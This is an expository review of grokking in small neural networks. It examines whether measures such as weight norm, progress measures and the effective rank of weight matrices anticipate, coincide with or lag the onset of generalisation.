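# Complexity measures that track the onset of grokking

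## What is grokking, and what would make a measurement an early sign of it?

Grokking is generalisation that happens long after a neural network has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training changes them step by step to bring the network's answers on a set of training examples closer to the correct ones. Researchers hold some examples back and test the network on them to find out whether it has learned a rule or only memorised the training examples. Accuracy on the two sets usually improves at roughly the same time. In a run that groks, accuracy on the training examples reaches 100% early, while accuracy on the held-out examples stays at the level of guessing for thousands of steps and then climbs to nearly 100%.

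The usual training curves give little hint of when a network will start to generalise. Researchers have therefore proposed other quantities as early signs, including the size of the weights and the compressed size of the saved network. But a change in one of these quantities may come before, during or after the start of generalisation, and the same change may occur in a run that never generalises. Calling a quantity an early sign therefore requires saying which event it precedes and how it behaves in runs without that event.

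### One training run

The standard example is addition modulo 97, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 96 and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The network is trained on some of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs and has to predict the answers for the rest. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units on 30% of the pairs, roughly 2,800, and kept the other 70% for testing. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The network produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 97 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

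Swaroop used AdamW, an optimiser that uses the network's errors to update its weights and adapts the size of the update for each weight. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With Swaroop's settings, the shrinkage is one part in a thousand per step, so a weight that received no other update would lose almost two thirds of its size in a thousand steps. Once the network has fitted the training pairs and the errors are tiny, weight decay is one of the main forces still changing the weights.

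Swaroop saved a copy of the network when training accuracy first reached 99%, while accuracy on the held-out pairs was still close to zero. By the end of training, held-out accuracy was above 99.9%. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with the modulus 113, again training on 30% of the table, in which test accuracy rose after about 10,000 steps. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the modulo-97 table, because with larger shares the networks generalise without the characteristic delay.

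Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), then at OpenAI, first described the effect in *Grokking*. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team found it by accident after leaving a small network to train far longer than usual. Their best-known curve comes from a slightly different run from the one above, which used half the table for division modulo 97 as training data and no weight decay. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level. They also found that networks took longer to generalise with less training data. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, with about 25–30% of the table in training, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalisation by 40–50%.

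### Fixing the events

All the timing terms are defined by when a quantity first reaches a given level. For a quantity S that changes during training and a level δ, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) defines the hitting time T = inf{t ≥ 0 : S(t) ≥ δ}, the first time S reaches δ, or infinity if it never does. The **memorisation step** is when training accuracy first reaches 99%. The **start of the rise** is when test accuracy first reaches a low level that is clearly above chance, such as 10%, and the **onset** is when it first reaches a high level. The **plateau** is the stretch between the memorisation step and the start of the rise.

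Studies differ on what counts as "a high level". *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts both the memorisation step and the onset at 99%, and *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) also dates the onset at 99%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses 95%, and counts a run as grokking only if it crosses that threshold at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data; when every step uses all of the data, epochs and steps are the same.) *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) uses 90%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% in three consecutive evaluations, because at high learning rates accuracy can swing back and forth across a threshold without settling. *A Spectral Theory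 of Grokking* (2026) sorts its runs into grokking and memorising at 90%, but dates the transition to the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches 10%.

Studies also differ in how they express the delay. Most subtract one step count from the other, but the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) divides them and notes that the result depends on the chosen threshold.

**Lead time** is the number of steps from a measure's alarm to the event it is meant to predict, so it depends on how that event is defined. In a hypothetical run, test accuracy passes 10% at step 8,000 and 95% at step 11,500, and the alarm comes at step 9,500. The alarm leads by 2,000 steps if onset is defined as 95% accuracy, but trails by 1,500 if onset is defined as the start of the rise, at 10%. A paper that reports only the 2,000-step lead makes the measure look like a forecast, even though a plot of test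 accuracy would already have shown the change.

The discrepancy can be far larger in real runs. In the division experiment of Power and colleagues, test accuracy barely rose above chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. A signal that appeared halfway through would precede near-perfect accuracy by about half a million steps, but test accuracy would already have begun to rise. It therefore helps to compare a measure's timing with both events. A measure is *anticipatory* if it changes before the start of the rise, *coincident* if it changes between the start of the rise and the onset, as the signal in the invented run does, and *lagging* if it changes after the onset.

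An early sign also needs a rule for when the measurement counts as a warning. Wang and colleagues, for instance, count a warning when their quantity exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. If the rule is chosen after looking at the curve, the warning can be placed almost anywhere.

### Runs that never generalise

A **false alarm** is an alarm in a run that never generalises. Counting false alarms requires **negative controls**, which are runs that memorise but cannot or do not generalise. The several ways to produce these controls are not interchangeable.

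Shuffling the labels is the most drastic control. Random answers replace the correct ones, so the table contains no rule and the network can only memorise. Generalisation therefore cannot cause any change in a measure during a fully shuffled run. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) shuffles the full table for addition modulo 113 to measure how much a network of a given size can store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses random labels to time memorisation on its own, and compares this with the time the same kind of network needs to generalise on the real task.

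Corrupting only some of the labels gives a much less clean control. Swaroop replaced 30% of the training labels with wrong answers, and the resulting networks had a final test accuracy of 0.40%, which is below chance. Yet when he read off the dominant frequency and phase of each unit's weights and rebuilt the network from ideal waves with those values, the rebuilt version scored 95.8%. The algorithm was largely present in the original network, even though that network did not generalize. A measure sensitive to that structure would give a false alarm in such a run, even though the structure it detected was real.

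A second method is to withhold weight decay. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, networks that learned addition and multiplication together reached 90% test accuracy after about 13,000 steps with weight decay at 1.0 and after about 98,000 steps at 0.1. With no weight decay, they did not reach it within the training budget, though the original division run also had no weight decay and did eventually generalise. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of run: those that ran out of budget, those that learned the wrong structure, and those built so that the ability cannot form. An alarm in a run that ran out of budget may be early rather than false.

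Too much weight decay can also prevent generalisation. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained many copies of a network with only 11,856 weights. The share that grokked rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero. Controls that vary weight decay share a weakness, because changing it directly changes many measures. If the weights shrink in the run with weight decay and not in the run without it, the comparison does not show whether the shrinkage had anything to do with generalising.

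Reducing the training data avoids that problem because the optimiser stays the same. Ootani trained models to compute (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 and counted a run as grokked if it reached 70% test accuracy. None of the ten runs trained on about 8% of the possible inputs grokked, while all five trained on 40% did. The caveat about training budget applies here too, because the waiting time grows steeply as data shrinks.

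Perhaps the most informative comparison is between runs with identical settings and different random seeds, some of which generalise while others do not. This takes many runs, because comparing one successful run with one failed run shows little. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters only the order of the floating-point additions, 49 of 300 seeds switched between grokking and not grokking, with no detectable change in the overall rate.

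### Whether, when, and already

Papers on early signs of grokking often fail to distinguish between predicting whether a run will generalise, predicting when it will, and detecting that it has begun to. A measure may do one of these well and be useless for the others.

It can be surprisingly easy to predict whether a run will grok. In the multi-task experiments above, the weight decay setting alone separates the runs that grok from those that do not, before the first training step. A measure that differs between the two groups may therefore only reflect that setting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they call norm signals strong indicators of which regime a run belongs to, but they look for a different signal to mark when grokking begins.

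Saying when is harder, and here a good correlation can mislead. Howe compared two alarm rules for the moment at which small language models learn to copy repeated sequences, one reading the training loss and one reading an internal component that forms earlier. Both ranked the runs by event time equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The loss rule gave a median of 50 steps' notice and the other 975. In effect the loss rule was detecting the event as it happened, which is the third task. (How such forecasts fare under proper scoring is a matter for the comparison of signals on runs that never generalise.)

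A measure can track the right internal change and still fail to show when grokking begins. Gning and Dohmatob show why in a model simple enough to solve. Their network has a coefficient θ on the one feature that determines the label and a vector of weights w on features that are pure noise. Its test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The coefficient can get close to its final value while the noise weights are still large enough to keep test accuracy low. Fitting the data, learning the feature and reaching high test accuracy are therefore separate events that can occur at different times, and in some settings the network never reaches high test accuracy.

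Another sort of evidence comes from an **intervention**, an experiment that raises, lowers or freezes a measure to see whether the onset moves. At the memorisation step, Truong and colleagues either froze the size of the weights or switched off weight decay. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three unaltered runs did. This is evidence that weight shrinkage matters in their setting. It does not show that watching the weights shrink gives useful warning, because a quantity can be necessary for the jump without changing distinctively when the jump happens.

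### Why not just plot test accuracy?

Test accuracy on modular addition is easy to plot, but it stays flat during the plateau. Wang and colleagues point out that loss and accuracy do not directly indicate when the transition will come, even in runs that eventually grok. A measure that changes during the plateau would contain information that the test curve lacks.

Modular addition is also unusual because every possible question and its answer are available. Outside such toy tasks, labelled test data may be scarce, and there may be no test for the ability in question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, adds that if an ability can appear after a little more training, testing intermediate versions of a model offers limited assurance about the final one.

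Not every proposed measure meets this need. The size of the weights can be computed without any data. Wang and colleagues' signal uses the network's confidence in the correct answer on 100 training examples, so it requires only training labels. Other measures require held-out labels, which removes one of the reasons for using them. Some, including the best-known early signs of grokking, require knowing in advance how the network will solve the task.

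### Progress measures, and the two losses that set the pattern

A **progress measure** is a quantity computed from the network's internals that changes gradually while test accuracy is still flat. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2022 work by Barak and colleagues on a different toy problem. It formally defines a progress measure as a function of the network's parameters and the step number whose value a second function can convert to 1 when the phenomenon occurs and 0 otherwise. This requirement is weak, since test accuracy with a threshold appears to satisfy it. Once the test set is fixed, test accuracy is also a function of the parameters. Nanda and colleagues ask for more, namely that the measure should precede the transition, have a causal link to it, and vary more smoothly.

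Nanda and colleagues' own two measures depend on knowing exactly how the trained network adds. They reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained to add a and b modulo 113 and found that it turns each number into an angle. For a handful of frequencies w = 2πk/113, the network represents a and b by their sines and cosines, combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), and gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies. When c is the right answer, every cosine in the sum equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ across frequencies and largely cancel. The network they studied in most detail used five key frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

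For each candidate answer, the network's scores over all pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 grid, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. One can then delete some of the waves and test how well the network performs with the rest.

- **Restricted loss** keeps the constant term and the 20 wave terms that make up the sines and cosines of w(a + b) at the five key frequencies, and deletes everything else. It shows how good the network's answers would be if they came from the addition algorithm alone.
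- **Excluded loss** does the reverse. It deletes the key frequencies, keeps the rest, and scores the result on the training data. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive the deletion almost intact, while answers that come from the algorithm should collapse.

Up to about step 1,400, excluded loss fell together with training loss and restricted loss stayed high, as expected of a network that was only memorising. From step 1,400 to about 9,400, training and test loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose, so the network was relying more and more on the key frequencies for answers it had previously memorised. Restricted loss also began to fall during this period. Test loss dropped suddenly only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. The jump in test performance therefore came late in a gradual process, and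 both excluded and restricted loss are anticipatory in this experiment, in the sense used above.

Neither loss would be much use as an early warning, however, because someone must train the network to the end, work out its algorithm and identify the key frequencies before computing either loss for the earlier steps. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures are typically developed this way, and that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective. False alarms are difficult even to define, since a run that never generalises may have no finished algorithm from which to read the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, and that they have no general criterion for predicting when the transition will happen.

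The details do not carry over reliably even within modular arithmetic. Swaroop's network had input weights shaped like square waves instead of smooth sinusoids, and Ootani's very small transformer did not arrange its numbers on the expected circle. General measures, from the size of the weights to the rank of the weight matrices, are meant to show the same early movement without requiring researchers to decode the solution first. Nanda and colleagues had already plotted the simplest of these, the sum of the squared weights, beside their two losses. It fell smoothly from about step 1,400 and more steeply from about step 9,400, and computing it requires no frequencies, labels or examples.

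## Does the size of the weights tell when a network will generalise?

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, ‖W‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), where n is the number of weights. Doubling every weight therefore doubles the norm. Some studies leave out the biases, the constants that a network adds at each layer. Others divide the norm by √n to get the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is roughly the size of a typical weight. Values of the RMS norm are not directly comparable with values of the undivided norm.

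In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made the weight norm the first general candidate for an indicator of grokking. They trained networks at a series of fixed norms and found that training loss was low at every norm above a certain value, while test loss was lowest in the "Goldilocks zone", a band around one particular norm. A network with a norm above this zone can fit its training data, but its weights have to shrink before it generalises. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, the norm rose during memorisation, peaked while the network was overfitting, and fell below its starting value as the network generalised. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

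This account can be used to predict when a network will generalise. If only weight decay changes the norm after memorisation, the norm falls as e^(−γt), where γ is the fraction lost per step, and reaches a critical value W_c after ln(‖W‖/W_c)/γ steps. A network at twice the critical norm, losing one part in a thousand per step, would reach W_c in about 690 steps. Using the formula to predict this requires knowing W_c in advance, so the critical norm would have to be much the same from run to run.

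### The norm at the onset

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa logged the RMS norm of the weights every 2,000 steps in six networks learning addition modulo 97, with one seed each. They put the onset of grokking at 99% test accuracy. In the five networks with layers 512 units wide, the norm at onset averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, although the grokking delay ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. In the sixth network, 256 units wide, it was 0.0695. Manir and Rupa conclude that there is a threshold norm and that the network's width appears to set it.

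That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of norm. Three of the five wide networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with about 1.15 million parameters each, judging by their layer sizes, and the other two are transformers with about 3.25 million each. Converting the RMS values to total norms gives roughly 24, 24 and 25 for the MLPs, and 29 and 46 for the transformers. The narrow network is the outlier on the RMS scale, but its total norm of about 30 falls within the range of the wide networks. Even on the RMS scale, the wide networks range from 0.0160 to 0.0254, and the two transformers have the lowest and highest values.

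The same data show that a threshold norm is a poor guide to when a network will generalise. Two of the MLPs differed in their activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. The GELU network reached the onset at a norm of 0.0225 after a delay of 26,000 steps, and the ReLU network at 0.0219 after 180,000. Part of the gap comes from weight decay, which was twice as strong in the GELU run. With equal weight decay, the GELU network still took only 54,000 steps, at a norm of 0.0236. In all six runs the norm dropped quickly at first and then levelled off, and generalisation began when it was near its lowest point. Because the norm changes so slowly there, a small error in the threshold can shift the predicted onset by thousands of steps.

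Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, measured the total weight norm of a small MLP at the onset of generalisation, defined as 90% test accuracy, with 12 to 16 seeds per setting. For addition modulo 59, they varied the share of the table used for training from 30% to 65%, and the norm at onset stayed between 54.8 and 56.4, a variation of 1–2%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also had little effect on this norm. At a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate moved the onset norm by less than 1%, while the time to onset changed sevenfold.

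Other settings changed the onset norm much more. It was about 49 with a weight decay of 3, 55 with 1 and 63 with 0.3. It also grew with the modulus, from 42 at modulo 29 to 67 at modulo 97. Truong and colleagues therefore claim a characteristic norm only for runs that share a task size, an architecture and a weight decay. They suggest that the norm depends on weight decay because it settles where the shrinkage and the training updates offset each other. If so, the simple formula above, which ignores the training updates, will tend to predict the onset too early.

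When they moved the accuracy threshold that defines the onset from 80% to 95%, the recorded norm changed only from 55.0 to 54.2. This makes the characteristic norm robust to the choice of threshold, but it also means that the norm barely changes during most of the rise in test accuracy. The change, about 1.5%, is no larger than the variation between training fractions. For forecasting, a norm reading can therefore indicate that a network is near the onset, but it can hardly locate the jump in accuracy.

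### Holding the norm in place

A stable onset norm could mean that a network must reach that value to generalise, or only that it usually happens to be there when it does. To distinguish these possibilities, Truong and colleagues controlled the norm directly. They first trained networks normally on addition modulo 59 and took the norm at the onset, 54.6, as the reference value. They then trained again from the same seeds, so that the starting weights, data split and early training were identical. Starting after the memorisation step but before the onset, they multiplied all the weights by a single factor after every update to keep the norm at ρ times the reference value. This clamp fixes the overall size of the weights, but the optimiser can still change their direction and shift size from one layer to another. They counted the steps until test accuracy reached 90%, using 16 seeds for each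 setting.

| ρ | Norm under the clamp | Median onset step, learning rate 0.001 | Median onset step, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm the clamp imposed. A few seeds at ρ = 1.30 did not generalise within 30,000 steps, but every seed did in a rerun with a longer budget. Generalisation therefore does not require one particular norm, at least within this range. The waiting time does depend on the norm, growing as exp(αρ), with α about 7.5 across four moduli from 41 to 71. Raising ρ from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies the wait by exp(7.5 × 0.1), or about 2.1. A network that needs 4,077 steps at its usual norm would need roughly 8,600 if its weights were 10% larger.

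Truong and colleagues summarise the effect as nineteenfold, the ratio of 27,925 to 1,492 steps. This ratio covers the full range from ρ = 0.85 to ρ = 1.30, but the exponential fits well only up to ρ = 1.15, or up to 1.25 in a finer sweep at modulo 59. If the exponential had held up to 1.30, the ratio would have been about 29.

The flattening of the curve at the highest norms, and with it the nineteenfold figure, may also be partly a numerical artefact. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), networks clamped at ρ = 1.25 reached the onset after about 25,000 steps in single precision, but had not reached it by step 60,000 in double precision. At such large norms, the network's probability for a correct answer can round to exactly 1, and Truong attributes the earlier transition to this rounding. At ρ = 1.15, the results in the two precisions agreed.

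A one-time change to the norm of the weights has little effect on when a network generalises. Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the reference norm, then let training continue freely. The median onset stayed within about 15% of that in the unaltered runs, because the optimiser brought the norm back. Starting from unusually small weights did not help either, since the norm returned to its usual course. Holding the norm at a multiple of the reference throughout training changed the onset time by a factor of 7.3, over a narrower range of 0.90 to 1.15. A single norm reading may therefore be a poor guide to the onset if something has just disturbed the weights.

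Truong also tested whether the repeated rescaling itself disrupted training. Four copies of one network continued training from the same state at step 800, after memorisation. The copy that trained freely reached the onset after a further 4,225 steps. The copy clamped at its current norm took 7,200, the one clamped 15% higher took 24,162, and the one clamped lower took 1,525. The three clamped copies were all repeatedly rescaled, so the difference between them comes from the size of the weights. None of the altered runs grokked in the freezing experiment in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, but Truong's result suggests that freezing a large norm may only have delayed the onset past the end of training.

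Below ρ = 1, the clamp does not differ from a change in weight decay, since free runs with stronger weight decay reach the same norms at the same speeds. It is less clear whether the two differ above ρ = 1. Truong and colleagues argue that no weight-decay setting reaches the slow states there, but they compare only weight decays of 1 and upwards. Their own runs with weight decay at 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, or ρ = 1.15.

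Clamping the norm of the weights shows that their size influences when grokking begins, but in a clamped run the norm stays constant before, during and after the jump in generalisation.

### Same norm, different delay

Larger weights usually produce larger logits. Once the logits are large, the probabilities computed from them are close to 0 or 1, and the training examples provide little further signal. Truong separated logit size from weight norm by dividing the logits by a constant τ before computing the loss. Because τ is not a weight, changing it does not change the weight norm.

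On addition modulo 59, networks at the reference norm reached the onset after 3,675 steps, and networks with the norm clamped 15% higher reached it after 12,600. With the same higher norm but τ set to 1.7, the onset came at step 3,450, so networks with identical norms differed in onset time by a factor of more than 3.5. Bringing the scores back to their usual size removed 83% of the extra delay at modulo 59 and 89% at modulo 97. Across twelve combinations of norm and τ, the size of the scores accounted for 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the onset time, while the norm alone accounted for about 41%.

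Truong measured the size of the scores at the onset itself, so the result does not show that it is a better forecast. The relation also depends on the loss function. The results above come from cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct answer. Under mean-squared error, which penalises the distance between the scores and fixed target values, a 15% larger norm multiplied the time to onset by 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy, and τ hardly changed the size of the scores.

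Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a common network component, weakens the link further. It rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, so enlarging the weights before it has little effect on the output. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at the onset varied by 15–17% across training fractions. Only the norm of the final matrix, which turns the internal signal into scores, stayed within 3–5%. Clamping any one group of weights, including that matrix, moved the onset by at most a factor of two.

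When they removed LayerNorm, the exponential law held again with an exponent of about 15, so a 10% larger norm multiplied the wait by about 4.7 instead of 2.1. So in a network with LayerNorm, the total norm includes both weights whose size matters and weights whose size mostly does not. The transformers in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also contain LayerNorm, which may help explain why they gave the highest and lowest values in that paper's group of five.

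Truong and colleagues found that the onset norm was less stable in sparse parity than in modular addition. In sparse parity, the answer depends on a few relevant bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. Weight decay again determined the onset norm and the learning rate hardly affected it, but the norm varied with the amount of training data.

### Networks that generalise while the norm rises

In all the unclamped runs so far, weight decay reduces the norm, but without it the norm can increase. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The norm increased during training, and the network still generalised late. They saw the same in a regression problem, where a network learned a quadratic function using plain gradient descent. They could also lengthen or remove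 the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which, like Truong's τ, does not change the initial weights.

Grokking can also occur when training penalises something other than the Euclidean norm of the weights. On addition modulo 97, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. In other runs they penalised the sum of the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. Both penalties produced grokking, and weaker penalties produced longer delays, just as weaker weight decay does. With the penalty on absolute weights, the Euclidean norm increased even as the network generalised, so watching for a fall in the norm would not have revealed the transition.

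Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, rewarded large weights by subtracting a small multiple of the squared weight norm from the loss. The experiment adapted a recipe from Liu and colleagues that produces grokking on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by using only 1,000 training images and unusually large initial weights. The norm falls in the standard version, but here it rose throughout training and test accuracy still improved late. This counterexample comes only from MNIST; in Golechha's other experiment, on film reviews, the norm fell as usual.

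Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report rising norms without weight decay, but their networks learned modular addition and subtraction partly from the outputs of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus. Networks trained with neither a teacher nor weight decay did not grok within 15,000 iterations. The experiment shows that a solution with large weights can generalise, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, which involves no teacher.

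Some training setups do fit the original account. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026), which compares optimisers, includes an MNIST experiment in which generalisation came entirely from the falling weight norm. The experiment used cross-entropy loss, only 200 samples and greatly enlarged initial weights. The paper notes that generalisation does not always come entirely from the falling norm.

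None of these results contradicts the clamp experiment, in which networks also generalised at high norms. Truong and colleagues argue that the norm controls when a network generalises if it sets the scale of the network's output, and that this control weakens under normalisation or when training favours a different property. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the findings, but it means that a falling norm is informative only if one already knows that the training recipe ties generalisation to shrinking weights.

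### Different outcomes on the same curve

A falling weight norm does not always distinguish one run from another. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST, starting from weights eight times their standard size and applying a small weight decay. They varied the amount of training data at each depth. With 5,000 images, test accuracy rose late, and later in deeper networks. With 7,000, the 4-layer network showed no significant grokking, while the 8- and 12-layer networks improved in two separate surges.

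The norm curves showed almost none of this. For networks of the same depth, they largely overlapped and fell smoothly throughout training, with no visible bend at either surge. This is probably because the training recipe largely determines the curve. When the initial weights are very large, most of the norm is left over from initialisation, and weight decay removes it at much the same pace whatever the network is learning. The norm then reflects how long the network has trained more than what it has learned. Fan and colleagues did find differences in the rank of the networks' internal features, which is a measure of internal representations rather than weight size.

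These overlapping curves also limit what one can conclude from the norm's early movement. Nanda and colleagues plotted the norm beside their two losses, and it began to fall before the network generalised. But a smooth decline that starts soon after memorisation does not indicate when the network will generalise, and on MNIST the same decline accompanied quite different test curves.

### Using the norm within one recipe

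The norm is most useful when the task, architecture, loss function and weight decay stay the same. One can then record the norm at onset in a few completed runs and use it to judge how close a new run is to generalising, without any test data for that run. In the modular-addition experiments of Truong and colleagues, this reference value would carry over to a new learning rate or a different amount of training data, whereas the onset step would not, since the learning rate alone changed it sevenfold.

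Reaching the usual onset norm does not guarantee generalisation. When Truong and colleagues held the weight norm at 0.85 times that value in networks trained on addition modulo 31, the networks memorised the training data, but their test accuracy rose only slowly and did not reach the onset level within the training budget. A rule that predicted generalisation once the norm fell to its usual onset value would have predicted it in all of these runs. The norm also predicts generalisation poorly when experimenters intervene in training, as the later comparison on runs that never generalise shows.

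The reference norm can change with the weight decay or the modulus. Training without weight decay can reverse the direction in which the norm moves, and LayerNorm can make much of the norm irrelevant. The reference norm for a new recipe therefore has to come from runs under that recipe that have already generalised. None exists for the first run, when a forecast would be most valuable.

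## Does the rank of the weight matrices fall before or after generalisation?

The weight norm adds up the squares of all the weights and ignores their arrangement, so one matrix may respond to its input in a hundred directions while another with the same norm responds in only ten. The rank of a matrix counts these directions. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered from a network trained on modular addition used five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so it needs only about ten directions. A matrix at the start of training is random and uses nearly all the directions it has, often around a hundred, so a network that learns this algorithm should lose rank at some point. For rank to be an early sign of generalisation, it must start falling before test accuracy starts to rise.

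A matrix stretches its input by some factor along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These factors are its **singular values** σ₁, σ₂, …, and the full list is its spectrum. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, but in a trained matrix almost all of them are at least slightly above zero, so the rank hardly changes. Researchers therefore use measures in which small singular values count for little, such as the **effective rank**, defined as exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the normalised singular values pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ. A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of exactly k.

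Suppose the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.213, and the effective rank is 3.36. Some researchers square the singular values before normalising. The shares are then 16/22, 4/22, 1/22 and 1/22, and the effective rank of the same matrix is 2.28. Others report the entropy itself, 1.21, under the same name. The stable rank, another common choice, divides the sum of the squares by the largest square, which gives 22/16, or about 1.4. A rank of 3.36 in one paper and 2.28 in another may therefore describe identical matrices, and a reported value means little without its formula. (The shape of the spectrum's tail, which some researchers describe with power-law exponents, is a separate measure.)

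Multiplying every singular value by the same factor changes none of these measures of rank. Weight decay shrinks all directions in the same proportion, so it cannot lower the effective rank on its own. The rank falls when weight decay shrinks every direction and the training updates restore only some of them, or when training enlarges a few directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Low rank and the drop in test loss

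In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values of every weight matrix in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. They largely followed the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, and defined effective rank as the entropy, without taking the exponential, divided by the matrix's full rank. When they trained on 30% of the addition table with a weight decay of 1.0, the held-out loss dropped suddenly at the same time as the rank of all the matrices fell. With the same data and no weight decay, neither the loss nor the rank fell in this way within the training budget.

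Weight decay affects the spectrum directly, so that comparison alone does not link low rank to generalisation. In a third run, the network trained on 90% of the table without weight decay. It generalised, and its rank fell from the beginning of training, even though many of its singular values were larger than 1. A solution can therefore have low rank without having small weights.

Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), added a test of a 12-layer MLP on MNIST, the same kind of network in which Fan and colleagues had seen the rank of the internal features fall. The rank of its weight matrices also dropped as it grokked. In a separate experiment, networks trained to memorise random labels ended with much higher rank than networks trained on the true labels.

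These results link low rank to generalisation but do not show whether rank falls before or after generalisation. The claim that the two coincide rests on plotted curves. In the run that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the drop in test loss took more than 4,000 steps, so a fall in rank could lead or trail the rise in accuracy by a thousand steps and still look simultaneous on such a plot.

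Rank also behaves differently in different matrices. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) studied an MLP whose first component is an embedding, a table that gives each number its own vector. With weight decay between 0.001 and 0.005, the rank of the embedding stayed largely stable throughout training. The rank of the next layer dropped while the network was fitting its training data, levelled off, then declined again as the network grokked. They conclude that rank alone does not capture the onset of grokking.

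### The lag in 29 transformers

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured the order of events directly. Their one-layer transformers had no LayerNorm and learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table, with a weight decay of 1.0. Of 30 seeds, 29 reached the onset, defined as 95% test accuracy, within 25,000 steps. Every network had memorised its training pairs by step 250, but the onset came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. This spread helps show whether memorisation caused a fall in rank, because such a fall would come at about the same step in every run.

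Mehendale and Chopra concentrated on the input matrix of the transformer's MLP block, which has 128 directions. Its effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, fell twice. The first fall came from the shrinking of the random starting weights. Weight decay multiplied these by 0.999 at every step, so only 2% of their original size remained by step 4,000, and the effective rank levelled off at about 60% of its initial value. This happened whether or not the network later grokked, so Mehendale and Chopra dated the compression only from step 4,000. An alarm triggered by any fall in rank would have gone off during the first fall, even in runs that never grokked.

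The second fall was steepest an average of 905 steps after the onset (standard deviation 506), and its steepest point came after the onset in 27 of the 29 runs. Runs with a later onset also reached this point later, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two times. Mehendale and Chopra defined this measure on their first 15 seeds, then trained models with 15 new seeds to check it and found an average lag of 850 steps.

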